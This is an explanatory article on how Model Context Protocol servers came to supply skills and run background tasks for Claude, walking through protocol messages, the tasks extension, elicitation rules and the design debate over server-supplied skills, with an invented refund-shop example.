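# Skills and background tasks supplied to Claude by MCP servers

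## MCP servers, tools and skills before November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, expanded what outside services can do once a user connects them to Claude. These services connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to other systems, and each runs a program called an MCP server. Until then, a server mainly gave Claude a list of actions it could take. *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a server can now also supply skills, which are written instructions for a particular kind of job, and can carry out a long job in the background while Claude works on something else. The server can also pause partway through to get information or approval from the user. The change matters because the people who run a service usually know best how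 to use it. It also lets those people write text that steers Claude.

MCP began as an internal Anthropic project. The company released it in November 2024, publishing a specification and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google in April, according to press reports cited in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the fund's top-tier members. By then there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI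 Foundation*. The project kept the same maintainers after the transfer.

### Hosts, clients and servers

People use MCP servers through a host, which is an AI application such as Claude or Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The host creates a separate client to communicate with each server. In an example from the official overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a programmer connects the code editor Visual Studio Code to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and the editor creates a client for it. When the programmer adds a server that reads local files, the editor creates a second client. A server can run on the user's machine, as the file server does, or on a company's computers, as Sentry's does. Anthropic calls a server that someone has linked to Claude a "connector".

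Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, each server receives only the information it needs, and no server can see into another. The host also enforces the rules on consent. But whatever a server returns goes into the conversation, where the model reads it. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* therefore warns users to make sure they trust a server before they connect it.

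MCP servers mostly offer tools and resources. A tool is an action that the model can call with named inputs. A resource is read-only content that the host can fetch from an address. For example, a database server might offer a tool that runs queries and a resource that describes the database's layout. Servers can also offer prompts, which are reusable templates for requests.

### An ordinary tool call

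Suppose a shop runs an MCP server for refunds with three tools, `find_order`, `check_return` and `issue_refund`. The messages in this example follow the protocol as revised on 28 July 2026.

The client first sends a `tools/list` request to get the server's list of tools. The server returns an entry for each tool with its name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and a formal list of the inputs it accepts. The host combines these entries with those from every other connected server and makes them available to the model. A member of the shop's staff then types, "Refund order 10482, the kettle arrived broken."

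1. The model matches the request against the tool descriptions and writes out a call to `find_order`, with the order number as input.
2. The host intercepts the call and routes it to the client for the shop's server.
3. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request. Without its metadata, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_order",
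    "arguments": { "order_number": "10482" }
  }
}
```

4. The server looks up the order in the shop's database and sends back the result under the same `id`, so that the client can pair the answer with the question.
5. The host adds the result to the conversation. The model reads it and either makes another call or answers the user.

The staff member never named a tool. The MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the request. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. Each host decides how the user sees and approves what is going on.

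Everything the model reads has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Developers measure that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tool descriptions and the results of calls both use up tokens. Too much text does harm well before the window is full. A post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), notes that models have more trouble following all of the text as developers add more. Claude Code now searches for tools by default instead of loading every definition at the start.

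### The missing instructions

Once the model has the order, it could call `issue_refund` straight away, but the shop may want the kettle back before it pays out. It may also require a manager's approval above £100, or waive its thirty-day limit for faulty goods. A tool description is a poor place for these rules, because the sequence of steps involves all three tools and the policy belongs to the shop more than to any tool. The model has to guess, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Extending Claude’s capabilities with skills and MCP servers* (2025). In *Skills Over MCP* (2026), Angie Jones, a vice president of the Agentic AI Foundation, compared the situation to selling a product without its manual and called the result "horrible Agent Experience".

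Users could spell out the procedure in every request, and some did. The other option, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit*, was to write and maintain their own skill.

Server developers could also use MCP's "server instructions", text that a server sends about itself. The host may place this text in the system prompt, which the model reads before the conversation. Microsoft (2025) used server instructions to pass on its rules for working with the Azure cloud service. GitHub (2025) recommended them for the kind of rule that the refund shop needs, such as always using one tool before another.

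There is some evidence that this worked. The 2025 post on the protocol's blog reports a test with GitHub's server, in which models had to review a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code). To attach comments to particular lines, a model has to open a draft review with one tool, add comments with a second and submit the review with a third. Models sometimes put all their remarks into a single comment instead. The author ran 40 sessions on the same code changes, half of them with an instruction that laid out the three steps. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini followed the sequence in 8 of 10 sessions with the instruction and 2 of 10 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 9 of 10 with the instruction and 10 of 10 without it. The whole gain therefore came from GPT-5-Mini. With only ten sessions in each group, Claude's one lapse is not evidence that the instruction made it worse. The test also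 scored only the order of the calls, not the quality of the reviews.

Server instructions are unsuitable for a full procedure. They take up room in every conversation, including those unrelated to refunds, and the same post advises developers not to write a manual, giving a 500-word text as an example of what to avoid. It also warns that hosts can ignore the instructions, so developers should not rely on them for critical steps, especially those involving security or privacy. The working group that later designed server-supplied skills noted another problem on the Model Context Protocol code repository: instructions loaded only when the connection started, so a host had to reconnect to get a new version. Some of the workflows the group had in mind were hundreds of lines long.

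### Agent Skills

Anthropic had meanwhile developed a format for long instructions that stay out of the way until the model needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced it in October 2025. A skill is a folder, and the only thing the folder must contain is a text file named `SKILL.md`. The file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and a description. The instructions follow in ordinary prose. For the refund shop it might read:

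```markdown
---
name: refund-processing
description: How to refund an order at this shop. Use when a
  customer wants money back or a return has arrived.
---
1. Find the order and check its date. After 30 days, refund
   faulty goods only.
2. Check that the return has arrived. For faulty goods, a photo
   is enough.
3. Above £100, get a manager's approval before you issue the refund.
```

If the customer paid by gift card, read references/gift-cards.md.
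```

The last line points to a supporting file in the same folder. A skill can have any number of such files, including further documentation, templates, and scripts that the model can run.

The model reads a skill's folder in stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. At the start it sees only the name and description of each installed skill, which Agent Skills' *Specification* estimates at about 100 tokens per skill. If a request seems to match a description, the model reads all of `SKILL.md`, which the specification advises keeping below 5,000 tokens. It then opens only the supporting files the task requires. Fifty installed skills would take up about 5,000 tokens at the start, compared with 250,000 if the model loaded every `SKILL.md` at the recommended maximum length.

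Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. Its instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, which Claude doesn't need to open when the user only wants a summary. The skill also includes a script that extracts the fields of a form. Claude can run the script without reading either the script or the PDF into its context window. The script also works the same way each time, which can't be guaranteed when a model follows written steps.

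A skill's description matters a lot because at first the model sees little else about the skill. Under the specification, the description can be up to 1,024 characters long and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description.

On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the format as an open standard. Microsoft had already built it into Visual Studio Code and GitHub, an Anthropic product manager said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard*, and the coding agents Cursor and Goose had adopted it. Anthropic also proposed that server instructions cover the correct use of the server's tools, and that skills cover how a team uses those tools for a given process. For Salesforce, the sales database, the server instructions would give the query syntax, and the skill would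 list the records to check first and describe how to lay out the result for the weekly review.

### Copies that went stale

In principle, a server for the tools and a skill for the procedure gave the refund shop what it needed, but users had to get the two separately. The server was at a web address, and the skill was a folder that somebody had to install. Jones had the same problem with Playwright, a program for controlling web browsers, whose makers released a skill to go with its command-line version. She found that the two worked very well together but that users had to install and maintain each one separately. The working group noted the more basic problem that people who connected a server had no way to know that a matching skill existed.

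Copied skills also go out of date. If the shop cuts its limit from thirty days to fourteen, it can update its server that afternoon, but every copied skill keeps the old rule until its owner replaces the file. *Skills over MCP* (Yahhi, 2026) describes a real case. Yahhi runs a goal tracker named AimYear with an MCP server, and each user had to copy its skill by hand into a folder for Claude Code. When Yahhi moved the skill to the server in November 2026, the copy on Yahhi's own machine dated from October and lacked two rules added since. This is a single anecdote about a small product, but if Yahhi, who wrote the rules, was using an outdated copy, other users probably were too.

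### The twenty-minute call

The refund shop's other difficulty was waiting for slow tools, which good instructions would not have solved. If the manufacturer recalls the kettle, the shop has to refund four hundred customers. The server's tool for this, `refund_batch`, settles each payment with the bank and takes twenty minutes to finish the list. The model calls it the same way it calls `find_order`. But in an ordinary call, the server replies only with the finished result, and the model cannot take its next step until the host receives it.

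*Claude重磅升级MCP* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that before the November release Claude had to wait for a tool call to finish before it could continue. If the call was waiting on a bank, a staff member who wanted a letter of apology drafted in the meantime had to wait too, even though the letter did not depend on the bank. MCP did provide for progress reports during long operations, which could reassure a user that the job was still running, but Claude still could not do anything else. For Claude to continue sooner, the server would have to be able to reply before it had a result.

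## How long tool calls became background tasks, 2025 to July 2026

If a server keeps the connection open until a slow job finishes, the call often fails, because many clients, and many of the machines that relay traffic between client and server, drop a connection after a set time. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the project's overview of background tasks, describes waiting this way as impractical beyond a few seconds. The user's laptop may also restart, which shuts down the client that was waiting for the reply.

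After a failure like that, an ordinary tool call gives the client no way to check whether the job is still running or to collect a lost result. Bansal and Chang (2025) point out in *Tasks* that the client can only call the tool again. This wastes the first run of a slow report, and with the shop's `refund_batch` it would pay four hundred customers twice if the server doesn't check for duplicates.

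Some server developers worked around the problem by splitting a slow tool into three: one started the job and returned a job number, another returned the job's status, and a third returned the result. The model had to call these tools itself, repeating the status check until the job finished, and models were bad at it. An Amazon team that split its code-migration tools found that the model made up job names if it hadn't listed them first. With a research tool, the model would check once, tell the user that it was "waiting" and end its turn, so it couldn't check again until the user wrote something. A tool for waiting fixed that, but the model couldn't do anything else while it waited. Every status check also required a call to the model. The host could not take over the checking because each server split its tools in its own way.

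### The first version of tasks

Bansal and Chang described these failures in SEP-1686, which they submitted in October 2025. A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is a numbered document proposing a change or addition to MCP. SEP-1686 drew on six cases from Amazon's own teams and its customers, including the two above. Companies in health care and the life sciences wanted to run jobs lasting several hours to predict drug interactions from hundreds of thousands of data points, and were likely to give up on MCP if it couldn't support them. Large companies wanted to start many business processes at once and collect the results later. Amazon's test platform couldn't run a full set of tests through MCP because the call would have timed out on one side or the other. In a system that used several AI agents to answer questions, one slow agent held up every agent waiting for it.

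All six accounts come from one company and give no failure rates, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem was. They are more useful for explaining why the workarounds failed. In both split-tool cases, the server worked correctly, and the problem came from relying on a language model to keep checking for the result.

SEP-1686 moved status checks into the host's software. The client marked a request as a task and got an immediate reply. It then checked the status at intervals (polling) with `tasks/get` and fetched the finished result with `tasks/result`. The 25 November 2025 version of MCP included the feature, which Techzine, a trade news site, called the most important addition in that release. Model Context Protocol (2025) labelled it experimental and warned that the design might change.

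### What SEP-2663 changed

The first version changed within six months. Chang and McCaffrey (2026) proposed a redesign, *Tasks Extension* (SEP-2663), in April 2026 on behalf of the project's Agents Working Group. The project merged it on 15 May, according to FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. The proposal lists the problems developers had with the first version.

The first problem was that a client had to fetch and remember the tool list before it could safely request a task. A server declared whether it supported tasks at all, and each tool declared separately whether it could run as one. The client had to mark every call it wanted to run as a task, but it was not allowed to mark a call to a tool without task support. Under SEP-2663, the client just declares with each request that it can handle a task, and the server decides whether to create one. `refund_batch` can return an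 ordinary result for three refunds and a task for four hundred, and the client doesn't need to know in advance which it will get. FastMCP describes the declaration as consent to receive a task, not a request for one.

Chang and McCaffrey called the second problem a "blocking trap". If the server had a question for the user halfway through a job, the client had to call `tasks/result` early to give the server an open connection for asking it. That call stayed open until the job finished, even though the feature was meant to avoid long connections. The redesign removed `tasks/result`. The server now puts its questions and the final result in its replies to `tasks/get`, and the client sends answers with a new request, `tasks/update`.

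An early draft let the client send its answers inside `tasks/get`. Clients repeat status checks freely when a reply goes missing, so each repeat might have submitted the answers again. Using a separate request for the answers adds one exchange each time the server requests input, but a status check then changes nothing and is always safe to repeat.

SEP-2663 also dropped `tasks/list`, which returned all of a caller's tasks. Some servers can't reliably tell callers apart, so the list could have shown people each other's tasks. The proposal also stopped servers from giving tasks to clients, which the 2025 version had allowed.

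Tasks also moved out of the main specification and became an extension, an optional addition to MCP with its own version numbers and maintainers. Chang and McCaffrey wanted to be able to keep changing the design without waiting for the next version of the protocol, and they intend to move it back into the main specification once it is stable and widely used. The main specification now has two releases a year on a fixed schedule, with the next due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's blog.

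Early adopters had to rewrite their code because the old and new versions of tasks are incompatible. The project's C# library doesn't convert between them. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the documentation for that library, says that when one side uses the old version and the other the new, the client gets an ordinary tool result. The job still runs, but the client waits for it as before. FastMCP had planned to remove tasks from version 4 and leave anyone who needed them on version 3, but it reversed that decision after SEP-2663.

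### The protocol version of 28 July 2026

The redesign was part of a larger change to MCP. Until July 2026, a client had to open a session before it could call a tool. It sent an `initialize` message and exchanged protocol versions and abilities with the server, which could issue a session number that the client had to attach to every later request. This was awkward for large services, which run many copies of a server behind a load balancer that spreads requests among them. Either all of a client's requests had to reach the same copy, or all the copies had to share a record of every session.

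The 28 July 2026 version of the protocol removed the opening exchange and the session number. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. The release announcement calls this a "stateless protocol core" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client can first send a `server/discover` request to find out what a server supports. Servers must answer that request, but clients don't have to send it (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

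Some servers still need to remember things between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The project recommends that the server return an identifier, such as a `basket_id`, which the model passes back in later calls. The project's post on the release candidate reports, without giving measurements, that this often worked better than a hidden session, because the model could see the identifier and carry it from one tool to another (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

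Tasks follow the same pattern, except that the client keeps the identifier and asks for the status. Each status check is a short request that contains everything the server needs to find the task, and no connection has to stay open between checks. The server still has to store the task somewhere. The client puts the task's identifier in a header so that a load balancer can send each check to the copy of the server that holds the task. Alternatively, all the copies can share one store. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for C#, a status check that reaches the wrong copy will not find the task unless there is a shared store.

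Skills suit this version too, because a host can fetch each of a skill's files with a request that any copy of the server can answer. When a server returns a resource, it now states how long the client may treat it as fresh, which gives the host a reason to replace an old copy. The July version also set up a formal process for extensions, so people could add a feature like skills without changing the core protocol. The first two official extensions were Tasks and MCP Apps, which lets a server supply an interactive display for the host to show.

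The project locked the text on 21 May and gave developers ten weeks to test it. On release day, its TypeScript, Python, Go and C# libraries supported the new version. The same day, Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that support was rolling out across its products.

### The life of a task

Suppose the shop's accountant asks for every order from the past five years. The server's tool for this, `export_orders`, takes about twenty minutes. The example and its numbers are invented, but the messages follow the text of the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension.

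The client calls the tool in the usual way. In the request's metadata, which the `find_order` example left out, it lists what it can handle:

```json
"_meta": {
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
    "elicitation": { "form": {}, "url": {} },
    "extensions": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks": {} }
  }
}
```

The last entry declares support for tasks. If a request omits it, the server must not create a task, even if the same client declared support in an earlier request. A server that can't handle the request without a task must return an error. The error code changed from −32003 in SEP-2663 to −32021 in the July specification, so a client written from the proposal may not recognise it.

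The server decides to run the export in the background and immediately returns a task handle:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "c41f0a6e-58d7-4b0e-9a53-7be2d19f6c08",
    "status": "working",
    "createdAt": "2026-08-03T10:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-08-03T10:00:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 30000
  }
}
```

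The server has to save the task before it sends this reply, so that an immediate status check will find it. The client uses the `taskId` in every later message about the task. The ID has to be hard to guess, because some servers let anyone who has it reach the task. SEP-2663 also requires the server to check the caller's permission on each request.

`pollIntervalMs` is the server's suggested interval between status checks, here thirty seconds. The server may refuse some checks if they come more often. `ttlMs` is the task's lifetime, here one hour from when the server created it, so a job that takes fifty minutes leaves ten minutes to collect the result. When the lifetime ends, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it. SEP-1686 originally counted the lifetime from the end of the job. The server can change both values while the task is running.

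The client now sends `tasks/get` with the task's identifier every thirty seconds. Each reply contains one of five statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What the reply also contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `working` | The job is running. | Sometimes a short progress message |
| `input_required` | The server needs an answer before it can go on. | All the questions still open |
| `completed` | The tool returned a result. | The result |
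| `failed` | An error in the protocol stopped the job. | The error |
| `cancelled` | The server has marked the job as cancelled. | Nothing further |

A task can move back and forth between `working` and `input_required`. The other three statuses are final.

The status `completed` means that the tool returned a result, which may be an error message. If the bank rejects every refund in a batch and the tool reports this properly, the task's status is `completed`. The status `failed` is only for protocol errors, such as a malformed request or a crash that the server's software turns into an error message. A host therefore has to check the result as well as the status before it shows the user that a task succeeded.

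Instead of polling, a client can have the server notify it when a task's status changes. The client sends a list of tasks to follow, and the server replies with those it will report on. Each notification contains the full state of the task, including any result. Servers don't have to offer this, and the C# library had not implemented it, so its clients depended on polling alone. A server can't send progress reports for a task as it can during an ordinary call, so it uses the short status message instead.

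None of this guarantees that the model can do other work while it waits. The extension explicitly lets a client do all the polling itself and hand over only the final result, so that older applications keep working without changes. In an application built that way, the model still waits twenty minutes. For the model to benefit fully, the host has to let the conversation continue and then tell the model when the result arrives. Bansal and Chang had already left notifying the model to the host, and Anthropic added it to Claude only with the November 2026 launch.

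### Cancelling a task

The client can send `tasks/cancel` at any time, but the server only has to acknowledge the message with an empty reply. It doesn't have to stop the task, which may keep running and still end as `completed` if the job finishes before the cancellation takes effect.

In the 2025 version, the server answered a cancellation with the task's current state. Chang and McCaffrey dropped this because in many systems a separate program does the work and controls when, or whether, it stops. The server often lacks this information when it replies, so the state it returned could mislead the client. A client that needs the outcome has to keep sending `tasks/get`. It is also allowed to stop tracking the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation, in which case the user may never learn how the job ended.

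Even a status of `cancelled` doesn't prove that the tool has stopped. When a client cancels a task under the C# library's built-in system, the library first changes the status and then signals the tool to stop. If the developer didn't write the tool to respond to that signal, it could keep working after the task is marked `cancelled`.

This matters much more for `refund_batch` than for an export, where the worst outcome is an unwanted file. If a manager presses "stop" after 150 of the 400 refunds, the other 250 customers may still get their money, and cancelling does not reverse the first 150. The shop has to check its payment records to find out who received a refund.

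### Questions to the user in the middle of a job

Elicitation is MCP's term for a server's request to the user. It was added before tasks, in the version of 18 June 2025, according to Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025). At first a server could only send a form, and MCP's rules barred it from asking for sensitive information, which ruled out jobs that required the user to enter a password or pay. The November 2025 version therefore added URL mode, in which the server sends the user a link to a web page.

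The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026). A form may contain text fields, numbers, yes-or-no questions and lists of choices, and the server can fill in default values. It can't contain nested sections, which keeps forms simple for hosts to display. A server must not use a form to ask for passwords, access tokens, payment details or anything else that would give access to an account or authorise a transaction. It may ask for a name or an email address. The host must make clear which server is asking and let the user correct the answers before it sends them.

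In link mode, the user enters the sensitive information on the web page, so it never passes through the host or the model. The host must show the site's address and get the user's consent before it opens the link, and it must not load the page in advance. The server must not put personal information in the link. It also must not send a link that already gives access to a protected account, since a malicious client could use one to impersonate the user.

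The user can accept, decline or cancel. "Accept" means that the user submitted the form or agreed to open the link. "Decline" means that they explicitly refused. "Cancel" means that they closed the window without choosing, in which case the server might ask again later. In link mode, "accept" doesn't show that the user finished the task on the page. They may, for example, have opened a payment page and left without paying, so the server has to check whether they finished.

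Under the July version, the server may send these questions only while it is processing a request from the client. Previously it sent them over a connection that it held open. During an ordinary call, the server now replies that it needs input and includes its questions. The client collects the answers and sends the original call again with the answers attached. It also returns a piece of text that came with the questions and records the server's progress, so any copy of the server can continue the job. Supabase, a database service, had wanted to use elicitation but couldn't easily do so because its server kept no sessions. Supabase's head of product said in the Model Context Protocol announcement that the new method removed this obstacle, and gave the example of a query that would delete data.

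In a task, the question waits on the server until the client's next status check. The server sets the status to `input_required` and adds the question to its reply. Suppose that the export has found phone numbers in the notes on some of the shop's old orders:

```json
"inputRequests": {
  "phone-numbers": {
    "method": "elicitation/create",
    "params": {
      "mode": "form",
      "message": "The notes on 412 orders contain customers' phone numbers. Do you approve exporting them?",
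      "requestedSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "approve": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
        },
        "required": ["approve"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The client sends the user's answer in a `tasks/update` request under the same label, `phone-numbers`. An approval looks like this:

```json
"inputResponses": {
  "phone-numbers": {
    "action": "accept",
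    "content": { "approve": true }
  }
}
```

The server has to read both lines, because the action is still `accept` if the accountant leaves the box at "no" and submits the form.

The label also lets the client show each question only once, even though the server repeats an open question in every reply until it has an answer. A server can never reuse a label within the same task, so a late answer can't be attached to a different question. If several questions are open, the client may answer them one at a time.

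A server that needs approval before it starts should ask during the original call and create the task only once it has the answer. The approval step inside a task is for matters that come up while the task is running, such as the phone numbers. Under the extension, a task "is not a higher-trust channel", so hosts must treat its questions with the same caution as any others. Whether these questions protect users depends on who answers them and how carefully.

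The C# library normally checks that a client can display a question before sending one, but it skips the check inside a task, on the grounds that a client that accepts tasks has to be able to handle or reject what comes with them. A faulty server might keep a task in `input_required` even after the client has answered every question. By default, the C# client gives up after sixty consecutive status checks that find the task in this state, then tries to cancel the task and reports an error. At one check every thirty seconds, that would take half an hour.

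### The export from start to finish

The accountant's export takes twenty minutes of work. In this example, the server finds the phone numbers after 8 minutes and 10 seconds, and the accountant's laptop later restarts to install an update.

| Time | The client | The server's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | Calls `export_orders` | Task handle, `working` |
| 10:00:30–10:08:00 | Checks 16 times | `working` |
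| 10:08:30 | Checks once | `input_required`, with the question |
| 10:09:00–10:11:00 | Checks 5 times while the accountant decides | `input_required`, with the same question |
| 10:11:15 | Sends the approval with `tasks/update` | Empty acknowledgement |
| 10:11:30–10:15:00 | Checks 8 times | `working` |
| 10:15:10–10:18:00 | Is offline during the restart | None |
| 10:18:00–10:23:00 | Checks 11 times | `working` |
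| 10:23:30 | Checks once | `completed`, with the exported file |

The job takes three and a half minutes longer than the work itself. The server spends 3 minutes and 5 seconds of that waiting for approval, including the 20 seconds before the client next checks and finds the question. The other 25 seconds pass between the end of the export, at 10:23:05, and the check when the client finds the result. If the client checked more often, it would find both sooner but add to the server's load.

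In all, the client checks the status 42 times. The host's software makes these checks, so the model needs to read only the result. With the old workaround of separate tools, the model would have had to make each check itself.

The restart doesn't delay the export, because the server keeps working while the laptop is off. But to find the export again, the client must have saved the task's identifier to disk, which the extension recommends but does not require. A client that kept the identifier only in memory would have no way to find the export when it came back at 10:18, because it can no longer use `tasks/list` to get its open tasks from the server.

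The one-hour lifetime gives the accountant until 11:00 to answer. If the answer had come at 11:05, the server could already have deleted the task and its eight minutes of work. Server developers who expect to wait for a person have to set a lifetime long enough for that person to respond.

A restart in the first second of the job would have been harder to recover from. If the connection breaks after the server has created the task but before the handle reaches the client, the export is running but the client doesn't know the task's identifier. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, described this gap in the 2025 version of tasks and noted that the client can't try again without risking a duplicate. The original text of SEP-1686 had the client choose the identifier, so the client could have asked about the task even without a reply. The published version had the side that runs the task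 choose it instead, and SEP-2663 left that choice with the server. For the accountant, trying again would at worst produce a second export. For `refund_batch`, the shop's developers need a safeguard, such as a batch number that the server won't process twice.

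## How the standard for server-supplied skills was designed, February to September 2026

While the Agents Working Group redesigned tasks, other MCP contributors worked on the refund shop's first problem, how to get its rules to the model along with its tools. They formed an interest group on 1 February 2026, according to the changelog in its charter on the Model Context Protocol site. Arcade, a company that runs gateways between businesses and MCP servers, writes that four projects had by then each invented a way of describing skills, and that no two were compatible.

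It was not certain that the group would produce a standard. According to its March project page, kept by Model Context Protocol, the group needed clear agreement on one approach and the backing of at least two of MCP's core maintainers to become a working group, which can write proposals with formal authority. The page also listed reasons to close the group, including a consensus that skills didn't belong in MCP at all. The members were reviewing SEP-2076, a proposal for a new kind of MCP feature, and considering a file named `skills.json` for the registry, MCP's public directory of servers.

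The interest group became a working group on 16 April. On 25 April its charter linked to a different proposal, SEP-2640. The group planned to use its fortnightly meetings through June mostly for SEP-2640, according to the meeting notice, Model Context Protocol's *Skills Over MCP Working Session [Bi-weekly]* (2026).

### A new primitive or an old one

MCP's developers call tools, resources and prompts "primitives", the basic kinds of thing a server can offer. SEP-2076 would have made skills a fourth primitive, whereas SEP-2640 serves a skill's files as resources. The Model Context Protocol charter traces the group's origin to the question of whether the existing primitives were enough.

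The case for a fourth primitive starts from who controls the other three. The model decides when to call a tool, the user picks a prompt, and the host decides what to do with a resource. A skill fits none of these, because the model should find it unaided, like a tool, but then has to read it instead of running it. In *Skills as a first-class MCP primitive/capability*, Reecepoulsen argued that each existing primitive fell short.

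A later proposal in the same spirit as SEP-2076, helloeve's *SEP for MCP-Native Skills*, raised the more serious objection that serving skills through resources confuses them with a server's data. The shop's price list and its refund procedure could both be short text files, but the model should treat only the refund procedure as instructions. A host that asks for the user's permission before loading instructions has to tell the two apart. helloeve also complained that skills at the time relied heavily on a file system and a command shell. This made them hard to move between applications and raised security concerns.

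Supporters of SEP-2076 could also point out that extensions are optional. If skills were part of the main specification, a developer could expect to find them wherever MCP worked. Arcade reports that fragmentation was one of the main objections while SEP-2640 was being drafted.

The main argument for using resources was that they left much less to build. The group first considered a new primitive, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, but resources already delivered read-only content, which is what a skill is. A developer can put the same `SKILL.md` on a disk or a server unchanged. The early drafts added no new messages to the protocol, so a host that already let its model read resources needed, in theory, no new code.

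A flawed design would also do less harm and be easier to fix as an extension. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, an extension's own maintainers can approve most changes to it, and each programming library can choose whether to support it. A flawed primitive in the main specification would have affected everyone who builds on MCP, and the project had just had to remove tasks from that specification.

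SEP-2640 was chosen, but its final version adopted ideas from the opposing side. Skills have their own addresses and two dedicated messages for finding them, so a host can distinguish instructions, such as a procedure, from data, such as a price list. Only file delivery still uses resources. This addresses most of helloeve's objection about data but not the one about fragmentation, because hosts can still ignore the extension.

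### Hosts that cannot read resources

According to Arcade, many MCP clients have never implemented resources. To support skills, these clients have to add both the messages for finding skills and the ability to read resources. Under SEP-2076, they would still have had to add support for skills, but might not have needed to support resources.

If a host doesn't support the extension, the user sees no error. The shop's tools still work, and the model still guesses at the refund rules. Skybridge, a framework for building MCP servers, warned developers in July 2026 that few hosts supported the extension and that the skills their servers supplied might go unused.

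Some developers therefore supplied the same text in a second way. olaservo's *[Demo] SEP-2640 Skills over MCP*, a demonstration built on GitHub's server, kept sending the old server instructions to hosts that couldn't read skills. PMCP's *Chapter 12.8* describes a Rust toolkit that also offers each skill as a prompt, generating both from one source so that the texts can't differ. In November, FastMCP added a route for clients without the extension (Nowack, 2026, *FastMCP 4.2*).

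Both fallbacks are worse than a skill. Server instructions still take up room in every conversation. A prompt does nothing until the user picks it, and the staff member who types "Refund order 10482" may not know the prompt exists.

### From an index file to two new messages

In the spring drafts, a server listed its skills in a file at a fixed address, `skill://index.json`. The client fetched this file like any other resource to find out where each skill was.

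Because servers didn't have to provide the index file, a client that didn't find one couldn't conclude that the server had no skills. *Add experimental MCP skills extension support (SEP-2640)*, a change to a command-line client written for the May draft, made the program look for the index first and, if there was none, search all the server's resources for addresses ending in `SKILL.md`.

By June the index had grown to hold the whole header of each `SKILL.md` and a checksum, according to draft code for one of MCP's own libraries by wachterjohannes (2026), in *[Schema][Server] Add Skills extension (io.modelcontextprotocol/skills) support*. It could also point to a compressed archive of the skill, which let a client fetch every file in a single read.

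By August the draft had replaced the index with two messages, `skills/list` and `skills/get`. A server that supports the extension but has no skills now returns an empty list, so the client no longer has to guess and can stop looking. The server can also compute its answer separately for each caller, which is awkward with a fixed file.

The design also dropped archives because, according to Arcade, unpacking them exposes the host to attack. In a decompression bomb, a file of a few kilobytes expands to many gigabytes and can fill the disk. An archive can also contain file paths that lead outside the folder where the host meant to unpack it. Every host would have needed defences against both. One package for the Go programming language, *skills* (2026), already limited the unpacked size.

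Without archives, a client has to send one request for each file, and the group postponed any way of fetching several at once. Arcade considers this fine for a single skill but less so for fifty. The number of requests depends on when the host fetches the files. If the shop had fifty skills with four files each, a host that copied everything would send 200 requests, while one that waited until it needed a skill might send one or two.

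Developers who had built on the drafts had to keep up with these changes. The Go package's release of 22 August still followed the version with archives. Four days later, OpenAI released support for server-supplied skills, although the proposal was still unfinished. On 11 September the working group added tests that check whether software follows the extension, and on 13 September the project merged SEP-2640 with the status "Final", according to the current charter on the Model Context Protocol site.

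The "Final" status applies only to the proposal. Lane (2026) reported in *Skills Over MCP Is Now Officially Beta* that the extension entered the Beta stage on 29 October. MCP's rules allow a Beta extension to change in ways that break existing software, although its maintainers should do this rarely and announce it first. To reach the next stage, Stable, the extension needs a client and a server that work together and come from independent developers.

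### The refund skill from discovery to use

The shop puts the two files of its skill, `SKILL.md` and `references/gift-cards.md`, on its MCP server. Some frameworks make this easy. The mcp-use framework, for example, serves whatever skills it finds in a folder named `skills` next to the server's code.

**Declaring support.** The client asks what the server can do with `server/discover`, and the reply includes this:

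```json
"capabilities": {
  "tools": {},
  "resources": {},
  "extensions": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/skills": {} }
}
```

The empty braces mean the extension has no settings. The client declares the same extension in the metadata of each request, as it does for tasks. In Arcade's account of the August draft, the server declares support during the old `initialize` exchange. Cornelißen reports that the published extension requires the protocol version of 28 July 2026, which has no such exchange. A server on an older version of MCP therefore has to upgrade before it can offer skills this way.

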